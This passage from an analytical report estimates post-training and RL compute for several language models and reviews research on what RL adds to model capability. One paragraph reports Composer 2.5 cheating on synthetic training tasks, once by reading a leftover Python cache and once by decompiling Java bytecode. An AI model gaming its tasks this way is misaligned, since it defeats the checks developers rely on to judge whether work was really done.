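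The 85% probably measures how much of the time the chips were busy, which can be high even when they do arithmetic far below their peak speed. If so, the RL percentages probably have the same fault, but outsiders can't repeat the token-based check there because the ledger has no token counts for RL. With Denain and Wu's 5–20% for RL and the token-based figure for continued pretraining, the total would be between 4.6 × 10²² and 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or a tenth to a quarter of the published number.

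This would also change which stage used more compute. In the ledger, continued pretraining used more than RL, but in the recalculation RL used at least as much as continued pretraining and perhaps four times more. The GPU-hours are the most reliable numbers in the ledger because they don't depend on utilisation.

### What the training changed

Chen and colleagues tested the starting model, the version after value re-alignment and the finished model. All the scores come from the developer:

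| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | After re-alignment | Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 24 categories | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 24.8 | 24.2 | 28.5 |
| General factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
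| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 54.0 | 47.7 | 48.3 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |

The gain on legal work is large. The rise in the average is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of it comes from two categories, political neutrality and long documents. Without them, the average gain falls from 5.5 points to 2.9.

Most of the improvement in both came before any RL. The score on long documents rose by more than 21 points after re-alignment alone. A change in political values wouldn't obviously make a model better at reading long documents, so the starting model's score of 53.0 may partly reflect how the test was set up.

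The remaining gains could come from continued pretraining, DPO, RL or a combination, and Chen and colleagues don't report the main scores between these stages. Their smaller experiments suggest each stage contributed. With the same amount of post-training, a model that had gone through intensive continued pretraining and averaging did better on legal and general tests than one that had not. Before RL began, DPO raised the best reward the model earned in a fixed number of attempts at unseen RL tasks.

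There is some evidence that RL specifically helps. Training on long research tasks improved the model on five of six measures of report quality. In the first RL stage of the smaller model, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 47% to 65%, but this evidence is weaker because the figures come from the same automated judging that set the rewards. Some later gains recovered earlier losses. In legal research reports, factuality fell from 0.85 in the starting model to 0.71 after re-alignment, then rose to 0.83.

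On four groups of tests, Qwen3.5-397B achieved much of the same improvement without the additional training by using about four times as much compute per question. Chen and colleagues had the model write three answers and then combine them into a fourth. This raised its average by 6.1 points to 71.2, just short of the 71.9 that Thomson-1.0-Large scored with a single answer.

### The missing line for the starting model

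Chen and colleagues conclude that Thomson-1.0-Large doesn't fall under the EU's stricter rules because they used 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the threshold of 10²⁵. This figure excludes the training that Qwen had already done, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training.

By the token-based formula, Qwen would have had to train on about 94 trillion tokens for its compute and Thomson Reuters' compute to add up to 10²⁵. Even if all of Thomson Reuters' chips had run at peak speed throughout, the company would have used only about 7% of the threshold. Whether the finished model's cumulative compute exceeds 10²⁵ therefore depends almost entirely on how much Qwen used.

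## Post-training compute as a share of pretraining compute

Thomson Reuters' ledger has no figure for Qwen's pretraining compute, so the later training can't be compared with it. For some other models, the developer or an outside analyst has given figures for both. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of training compute. For the models below, which date from December 2024 to May 2026, later training used anywhere from less than 0.01% of the pretraining compute to more than five times as much.

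Each ratio is post-training compute divided by pretraining compute, so 100% means equal amounts. If three-quarters of a model's total compute came after pretraining, the ratio is 300%. Most of the figures come from the developers, but the estimates for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning come from *How far can reasoning models scale*, a May 2025 analysis by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI.

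| Model | Later training | Pretraining | Ratio | Left out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | 5,000 GPU-hours | 2,783,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% | Training of the R1-series models that supplied reasoning data | Measured |
| DeepSeek-R1, Jan 2025 | 147,000 GPU-hours | 2,783,000 GPU-hours | 5.3% | Experiments on a smaller model | Measured |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, by May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP (RL only) | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.4% | Supervised fine-tuning; training of DeepSeek-R1, which wrote some of the data | Estimated |
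| Phi-4-reasoning, by May 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (RL only) | No figure | Under 0.01% | Supervised fine-tuning; training of o3-mini, which wrote some of the data | Estimated |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Dec 2025 | No figure | No figure ("cost") | Over 10% | Unclear | Claimed |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, Dec 2025 | Up to 221,000 GPU-hours | 1,038,000 GPU-hours | Up to 21% | Later Olmo 3.1 runs | Estimated from measured days |
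| Composer 2, Mar 2026 | About 75% of "compute" | About 25% | About 300% | Split between continued pretraining and RL | Claimed |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | 85% of "compute" | 15% | About 570% | The same split | Claimed |

### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

DeepSeek made R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It first used RL to train an experimental reasoning model, R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this took 512 H800 GPUs about 198 hours, and R1 itself then took the same GPUs roughly 80 hours. Creating the examples for supervised fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is

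512 × 198 + 512 × 80 + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 GPU-hours.

At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $294,000. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses the same price to calculate a training cost of $5.576 million for V3, with 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training.

R1-Zero accounts for more than two-thirds of R1's post-training compute. Without it, the ratio would fall from 5.3% to 1.7%. But DeepSeek used R1-Zero's answers to make the first reasoning examples for R1, so it could not have trained R1 in the same way without the earlier model. Similarly, the 0.2% for DeepSeek-V3 is low because its 5,000 GPU-hours leave out the training of the R1-series models from which DeepSeek transferred reasoning skill to V3.

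Measured in FLOP, R1's ratio is probably even lower. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the GPUs used to train R1 could have performed at most about 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. At the 5–20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for RL, they would have performed between 2.6 × 10²² and 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which gives a ratio of roughly 1% to 3.5%. This fits the estimate in *How well does RL scale* that RL raised the total training compute of the first reasoning models to only about 1.01 times that of their base models.

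Before DeepSeek published the GPU-hours, Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL took 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost $1 million, or 20% of V3's pretraining cost. The disclosed GPU-hours cost less than a third of that estimate, and the chips could not have performed 6 × 10²³ operations in that time in 16-bit arithmetic, even at full speed. The estimate assumed that DeepSeek generated about 2 trillion tokens, which was probably several times too many. An outsider guessing the number of rollout tokens can easily be wrong by this much, even about a model whose method is public.

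### The same run can give very different ratios

Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours for RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra, almost as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek used for R1. But this was only about 0.4% of the pretraining compute, because Nvidia developed its model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The estimate uses Epoch AI's assumption that the chips ran at 30% of peak speed during RL. At 5–20% of peak speed, the share would be 0.06–0.25%.

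Phi-4-reasoning needed far less RL compute. It was trained with RL for only 90 steps, each using eight answers to each of 64 problems. If an answer averaged 10,000 tokens, the model generated about 460 million tokens. Epoch AI multiplied this by 6 and by the model's 14 billion parameters to get 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Including the compute used to generate the answers would raise the result by a third, which makes no practical difference.

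Both developers first fine-tuned their models on reasoning examples generated by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 for Nvidia and OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft. Much of the RL behind the finished models was therefore done on those stronger models, and neither ratio includes it. A modifier who can get good reasoning examples from another model may need very little RL, so a low ratio is weak evidence that a model has benefited little from RL.

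### DeepSeek-V3.2 and Olmo 3

By the end of 2025, developers of open-weight models were using more compute for post-training relative to pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the "pre-training cost", and attributes open models' weakness on hard tasks to too little post-training compute. If this refers to the cost of DeepSeek-V3's original pretraining, 10% is about 266,000 GPU-hours, or 1.8 times the GPU-hours used for R1.

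It is hard to tell what the 10% includes. DeepSeek trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and search, each with a large amount of RL. It then trained the final model on their answers and ran more RL on it. If the 10% covers only the final model, the true ratio could be considerably higher.

DeepSeek had also continued pretraining V3.2 on about 946 billion tokens, mainly to adapt the model to a form of attention that needs less compute. At DeepSeek-V3's rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, this would take about 170,000 GPU-hours, or 6% of the original pretraining. This is a rough estimate, because long texts and the new form of attention would change the rate. Counting this stage as post-training instead of pretraining would raise a 10% ratio to about 16%.

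*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how long each training stage took, but not its share of compute. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of post-training, which suggests a ratio of 19%. But the first 9.5 days of pretraining used only 512 GPUs, while the rest used 1,024, for a total of about 1,038,000 GPU-hours. If post-training kept all 1,024 GPUs busy, it took about 221,000 GPU-hours, or 21% of the pretraining total.

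Their cost of $2.75 million covers all 1,024 GPUs for 56 days at $2 per GPU-hour, including about $230,000 for GPUs that this model did not use at the start.

The 9 days cover supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RL. They include repeated runs of each stage, because Ettinger and colleagues tried several settings. This makes the figure hard to compare with R1's, which covers only the runs that DeepSeek chose to list. If the Olmo team ran each stage four times and kept one result, the runs behind the final model would come to about 5% of pretraining, nearly the same share as for R1.

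### How much compute went into Composer 2

Composer 2 is a programming model from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor released it in March 2026 without naming the base model, then confirmed that it was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 after users found references to Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, and the rest came from Cursor's own training.

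The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes that training. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. Cursor continued its pretraining on a large dataset, mostly of code, with a shorter stage on long texts and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning. Cursor had first tested the approach on a smaller Qwen model, giving three versions different amounts of continued pretraining and then the same RL. The versions that predicted code better also earned higher rewards.

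Cursor then trained the model with RL on software tasks in simulated sessions of its own editor. Fireworks AI ran the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each step, Cursor sent the clusters only the changes to the weights, which came to a few gigabytes for the trillion-parameter model. Robinson's three-quarters is the share for continued pretraining and RL combined, not for RL alone.

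Robinson's figure makes it possible to estimate the total:

total compute = 6 × 32 billion × Kimi K2.5's training tokens ÷ the base model's share.

The token count is uncertain because Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 by continuing from an earlier model, Kimi K2. The base could mean the second round of training alone, at roughly 15 trillion tokens, or both rounds, at roughly 30 trillion. The table shows results for both assumed token counts, with "about a quarter" ranging from 20% to 30%.

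| Base model's share | Total, 15 trillion tokens | Cursor's part | Total, 30 trillion tokens | Cursor's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 25% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 30% | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

Most of these totals are above 10²⁵ FLOP, but one is just below it. The formula leaves out attention and Moonshot's own post-training, and including either would raise the totals.

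Cursor's part is large but plausible. Performing 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 20% utilisation, on chips with the same peak speed as Thomson Reuters' B200s, would take about 5.3 million GPU-hours. That is some 60 times what Thomson Reuters used, and would cost roughly $27 million at $5 per GPU-hour. Cursor could probably afford this, since in April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy the company for $60 billion, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

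A bigger problem is that Robinson may not have meant FLOP by "compute". If he meant GPU-hours, Cursor used three times as many as Moonshot. Suppose both companies' chips had the same peak speed, but Moonshot's ran at 35% utilisation and Cursor's at 10%. With 15 trillion tokens, the total would then be only 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If utilisation was equal but Cursor's chips were 2.3 times as fast, the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cursor trained on new B300 chips and used 8-bit and even 4-bit arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per hour, so the ratio of the two companies' GPU-hours could differ considerably from the ratio of their FLOP.

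If Robinson meant spending, the share might also include the CPUs that ran the simulated coding sessions. Cursor ran hundreds of thousands of these sessions at once in each of several clusters, and a FLOP count based on the model and its tokens would omit the CPUs' work. Composer 2's total was probably on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP, but Robinson's statement is too vague to determine whether it was above or below that number.

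### The 85% figure for Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May 2026. On its product page, Cursor attributes 85% of the model's compute to "additional training and RL". The newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) described this 85% as post-training and RL, omitting the continued pretraining. As with Composer 2, Cursor gives no separate figure for RL.

If the base model accounts for 15% of the compute, the same formula gives a total of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 15 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for 30 trillion. The comparison between the two Composer models is more reliable than either total, because both started from Kimi K2.5 and the token count cancels out. If Cursor measured compute in the same unit each time, its own training rose from 3 times the base model's compute to 5.7 times, an increase of about 90%. If the base model's share in Composer 2 was between 20% and 30%, the increase was between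 40% and 140%.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a change of optimiser for continued pretraining, which suggests that Cursor repeated that stage from Kimi K2.5's weights rather than continuing from Composer 2. If so, the 85% probably leaves out the compute for Composer 2, although Cursor must have learned a good deal from it. Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times the compute of Composer 2.5, the larger model would take at least 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

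### Epoch AI's forecast that RL would catch up

In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast that compute for reasoning training could reach the level of the largest training runs within about a year. Epoch AI based this on OpenAI's statement that o3 had used ten times as much training compute as o1, released four months earlier, and interpreted the statement as referring to RL compute. The largest training runs then used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and their compute was growing about fourfold a year. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would soon reach that level, and after that it could grow no faster than total compute.

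Epoch AI had to guess how much compute RL started with, and used its estimate for R1 as a guide. If RL compute grows tenfold every 3 to 5 months, it would take 7 to 11 months to go from 6 × 10²³ FLOP to 10²⁶. R1's actual GPU-hours suggest a start at 10²³ FLOP or less, so reaching 10²⁶ would take at least 9 to 15 months. The correction delays the forecast by a few months but doesn't change the argument, provided the rapid growth continued.

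Epoch AI also gave reasons why it might not. Developers could run out of suitable problems, and skills learned in mathematics and programming might not carry over to other work. Cursor faced the first difficulty when Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, so it generated 25 times as many artificial tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type, Cursor deleted a feature from a working program and had the model rewrite it. The new tasks kept training useful but also gave the model new ways to cheat. In one case, the model worked out the format of a leftover Python cache and found the signature of a deleted function in it. In another, the model decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. At least in programming, the supply of problems seems to have depended more on cost and care than on any hard limit.

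The later figures support part of the forecast. DeepSeek and the Olmo team had reached 10–20% by December 2025, compared with 5% for R1. By March 2026, Cursor had used more compute on its own training than went into its starting model, though an unknown part of that was continued pretraining. But the forecast was about the absolute size of the largest runs, and on the estimates above, Cursor's part of Composer 2 was still between a fifteenth and a quarter of 10²⁶ FLOP. None of these figures comes from OpenAI or the other leading developers the forecast was mainly about, so they can't confirm it.

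### Experiments and failed runs

These ratios count only the runs that produced the finished model, except for Olmo 3's, which includes repeated post-training runs. Developers usually leave out other work because it is hard to assign to one model. A single experiment may guide several models, and some of the models a company trains are never released. DeepSeek first tried its RL method on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100 GPUs, and the 147,000 GPU-hours for R1 don't include that work.

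Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, roughly a tenth of its $5 billion spending on computing for research and development. Over roughly the following year, MiniMax spent $141 million on such computing and Z.ai spent $216 million. MiniMax's 22.6% share for final runs depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

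Including experiments could change the ratio a great deal, depending on how a company divides them between pretraining and post-training. Suppose DeepSeek's final runs for V3 and R1 also made up a tenth of its computing. If it divided the other nine-tenths in the same proportion as the final runs, post-training would still be 5.3% of pretraining. If it split the nine-tenths evenly, the ratio would be 83%. Developers do not publish this division.

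Whether to include experiments depends on what the ratio is for. Failed runs never affected the released weights, so leaving them out makes sense when estimating how much training a model received. They should be counted when estimating how much compute it took to discover the method. A modifier who follows a published method can avoid much of that compute, though Denain and Wu found only weak evidence that companies behind the frontier do so. They expected such companies to spend a larger share on final runs, which was true of MiniMax but not clearly of Z.ai.

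## How much capability reinforcement learning adds

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of a large gain from RL alone. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had no post-training, and rewarded it for correct final answers in the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

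Results outside mathematics and programming were mixed. The score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 64.4% to 68.9%, while the score for following instructions fell from 58.6% to 46.6%.

The starting score of 15.6% probably understates what DeepSeek-V3-Base could do, because a model that has only been pretrained often produces rambling text or gives its answer in a format the checker can't parse. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant built on the same base, scored 39.2%, although its training included some reasoning generated by R1-series models.

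### Counting success over many attempts

Researchers try to tell new ability from greater reliability by comparing pass@k before and after RL, with k in the hundreds or thousands. They sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, it is 56/252, so pass@5 is about 78%. A simpler method would estimate the success rate as 20% and calculate 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, but this gives too low a figure on average. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

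RL can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Take a test with only two problems:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is a much better choice for anyone who asks only once. But it will never solve problem B, which the starting model will almost certainly solve given enough attempts.

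### Starting models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in nearly all their experiments. On six mathematics tests, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to their RL-trained versions, using k up to 128 or 1,024. The RL-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The curves for programming and visual reasoning were similar.

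They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The fall in pass@256 on new problems means that the model could no longer solve about 43 of them in 256 attempts. Pass@1 on the new problems rose mostly in the first 150 steps, and most of the fall in pass@256 came after that.

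At large k, a model may reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The starting model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a random program almost never passes its tests.

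On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, however, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL doesn't give a model fundamentally new reasoning ability. Their evidence supports this for modest runs on small and medium-sized models, but not for RL in general. The run in the table drew 128 questions per step from a set of 2,000, so it went through the set about 29 times. That much repetition could itself have narrowed the range of the model's answers. Using 32 rollouts per question instead of 8 improved pass@128, though the starting model still scored higher. The run was also small, and would have taken only about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP even if every answer had reached the limit of 8,192 tokens.

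### Evidence that RL can widen a model's reach

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is the main counter-example. The company's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes this kind of training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which took about 16,000 H100-hours and used 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The developers sampled at a high temperature, which makes answers more varied, and replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training whenever progress stalled. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming, and the average score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points.

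*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares the ProRL model with its starting model at very large k:

| Task | k | Starting model | ProRL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 1 | 14.0% | 100% |
| Graph colouring | 64 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 1 | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Boxnet (a planning puzzle) | 1 | 2.4% | 9.7% |
| Boxnet | 8,192 | 33.2% | 47.5% |

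In ordinary graph colouring, RL made the model reliable at problems it could already solve within 64 attempts. Boxnet looks different because extra attempts weren't reducing the ProRL model's lead over its starting model, which was 13.5 points at 4,096 attempts and 14.3 at 8,192. However, *The Invisible Leash* also lists tasks on which the ProRL model covered fewer problems than its starting model.

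Answer format may explain some of the apparent expansion. NVIDIA found that the starting model usually formatted its puzzle answers as if for a mathematics test. The puzzle checker rejected that format, so the model failed even easy arithmetic. If a model used the right format in one attempt out of 100, only about 82 of 8,192 attempts could be marked correct.

Cursor's result for Composer 2 is more relevant to current uses of RL, because the model works through long software tasks with tools. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, both the average score and the best score out of K attempts rose steadily on held-out tasks during RL. Cursor concludes that RL improved the model's coverage of correct solutions as well as its reliability. But Cursor doesn't give a value for K in its discussion, and the result depends heavily on it. At K = 8, for example, the best score would probably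 rise even if RL only made existing solutions more likely.

*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) has the same weakness. Its RL-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B stayed well ahead of their starting models up to k = 16 attempts, but many starting models in Yue and colleagues' tests caught up only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

### What could reconcile the results

GRPO can learn from a correct solution only if one appears in a rollout. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance. With small groups, training mostly reinforces solutions to problems the model already solves fairly often, and rare solutions can disappear. *BroRL* (2025) tested larger groups on the ProRL model. With 16 rollouts per question, the model's three average scores stayed almost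 flat or fell slightly after another 134 hours of training. With 512, the scores were higher after 98 hours, and after 174 hours they were 1.0 to 1.6 points above the 16-rollout results. Broader sampling seems to help, but the gain at this stage was small.

The choice of task probably matters too. Qwen2.5 was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, so it already had most of the methods it needed before reinforcement learning began. Artificial puzzles such as Boxnet are less familiar and leave more methods to discover. Training data could also explain part of the difference between Yue and colleagues' results and Cursor's, since Cursor never trained on the same problem twice.

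A convincing test would use new problems whose answers can't be guessed, give the starting model examples of the required format, and run both models at values of k large enough for the curves to flatten. This would be very expensive for long software tasks, which may be why nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

The dispute matters less to someone who just wants to use the model. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is useful only if something can pick it out from the 999 failures. Differences in reliability also compound over long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and any failure ruins it, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time finishes about 1% of tasks, while one that succeeds 99% of the time finishes 82%. RL could therefore produce what looks like a new ability by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

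### Are the gains on Qwen models real?

Much of the published research uses Qwen models, and some of their gains do not depend on correct rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on the MATH-500 test rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score, but neither random rewards nor rewards for wrong answers did much for Llama and OLMo models. They argue that GRPO's limit on probability changes favours whatever the model already tends to do, and that this Qwen model often reasons in code, which helps it with mathematics.

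Memorisation is another problem. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word for more than half of them, but for none of the problems in a test that appeared after the model's release.

Given these findings, a large jump on MATH-500 is weak evidence of better reasoning. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 34.5% to 74.4% in the first 150 training steps, but before training the model could already solve 96.2% of the problems within 256 attempts. They gave the starting model no worked examples, and they note that such models often format answers badly without them. Much of the 40-point gain probably came from learning to present answers properly.

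Some of the gains remain on newer problems. DeepSeek applied about 10,000 RL updates to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first public reasoning models, so its training data could not have included their answers. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Qwen's instruction-tuned version. The 2025 problems did not exist when Qwen trained the starting model. DeepSeek-R1 solved 75% of the AIME 2025 problems, close to its 79.8% on the 2024 test. Yue and colleagues also found the pass@k pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, so it isn't unique to Qwen.

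### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to find out how performance grows with RL compute. For a fixed model and set of training problems, they fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B controls how steeply the curve climbs. Together, C_mid and B describe the run's efficiency.

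For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, the fit gave a ceiling of 0.645 and B of 1.70. That value of B implies the following:

| Compute | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Half of C_mid | 24% |
| C_mid | 50% |
| 2 × C_mid | 76% |
| 4 × C_mid | 91% |
| 10 × C_mid | 98% |

Once a run has used ten times C_mid, the developer can gain almost nothing by continuing it unchanged. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve mainly describes progress on one kind of task. Scores on AIME 2024 also rose.

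The ceiling depends on the training method. In an early version, doing the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the error margin of 0.02. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it but slowed progress at first, so a short trial could lead a developer to choose the worse method. Changes such as how GRPO scales its advantages mostly affected efficiency.

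A larger starting model helped more than extra RL. Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute. Khatri and colleagues measure compute in GPU-hours, and Scout needs about twice as many operations per token, so the ratio may be different in FLOP.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau appears late, after most runs with limited compute would have ended. Before that, a simpler formula in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points fits about as well as the one with a plateau. Both formulas reliably predicted mathematics results up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but predictions for programming and planning were less accurate.

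### How much a model can learn from so little feedback

In the Oxford Martin essay on RL's inefficiency, Toby Ord estimates that pretraining provides a thousand to a million times as much information per unit of compute as RL. R1-Zero's training allows a rough check. Its 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts gave at most 5.3 million right-or-wrong verdicts, or 5.3 million bits, over about 101,000 GPU-hours. At 3 bits per token, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens gave about 44 trillion bits over 2.66 million GPU-hours. Pretraining therefore provided about 320,000 times as much information per GPU-hour, which is within Ord's range.

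R1-Zero's AIME score rose by 62 points even though the rewards used to train it would fit in less than 0.7 megabytes. That is too little to contain much new knowledge of mathematics, but it may be plenty to identify which of the model's existing approaches work. On this view, Ord's calculation and Yue and colleagues' results support each other, because RL can improve scores a lot with very little information when the starting model already has the ability.

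The number of bits in the rewards doesn't strictly limit what a model can learn, though. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. Its search procedure gave it a richer signal than wins and losses, but all of that signal came from computation rather than human examples. A language model that can run programs and observe the results has a similar source of information. RL methods also differ in efficiency, as Khatri and colleagues showed, so a fixed exchange rate between RL compute and pretraining compute would be misleading even for one model.

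### Small models learn more from a stronger model

For a small starting model, imitating a stronger one usually works better than RL. This is called distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open-weight models on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. It also trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL alone for more than 10,000 steps:

| Test | RL only | Distillation only |
|---|---|---|
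| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation probably took little compute as well. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, training a 32-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, excluding the compute used to train R1 and generate the examples.

Early in the project, DeepSeek found that RL produced no meaningful improvement on AIME in models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. The models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. RL later worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, so small models can benefit from it, but that model was already specialised in mathematics.

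Distillation also does better on the measure where RL does badly. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every k they tested. Distillation taught the model methods it had not used before, which RL on its own answers might never have produced.

Distillation and RL work well together. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), RL on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model first lowered its AIME 2024 score, because the developers limited answers to about 8,000 tokens. Once the score had recovered, they doubled the limit, and the score rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps before levelling off. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines the two more closely. It uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies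 RL. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This is good evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the new problem-solving methods came from the teacher.

### Training for the best answer instead of the average

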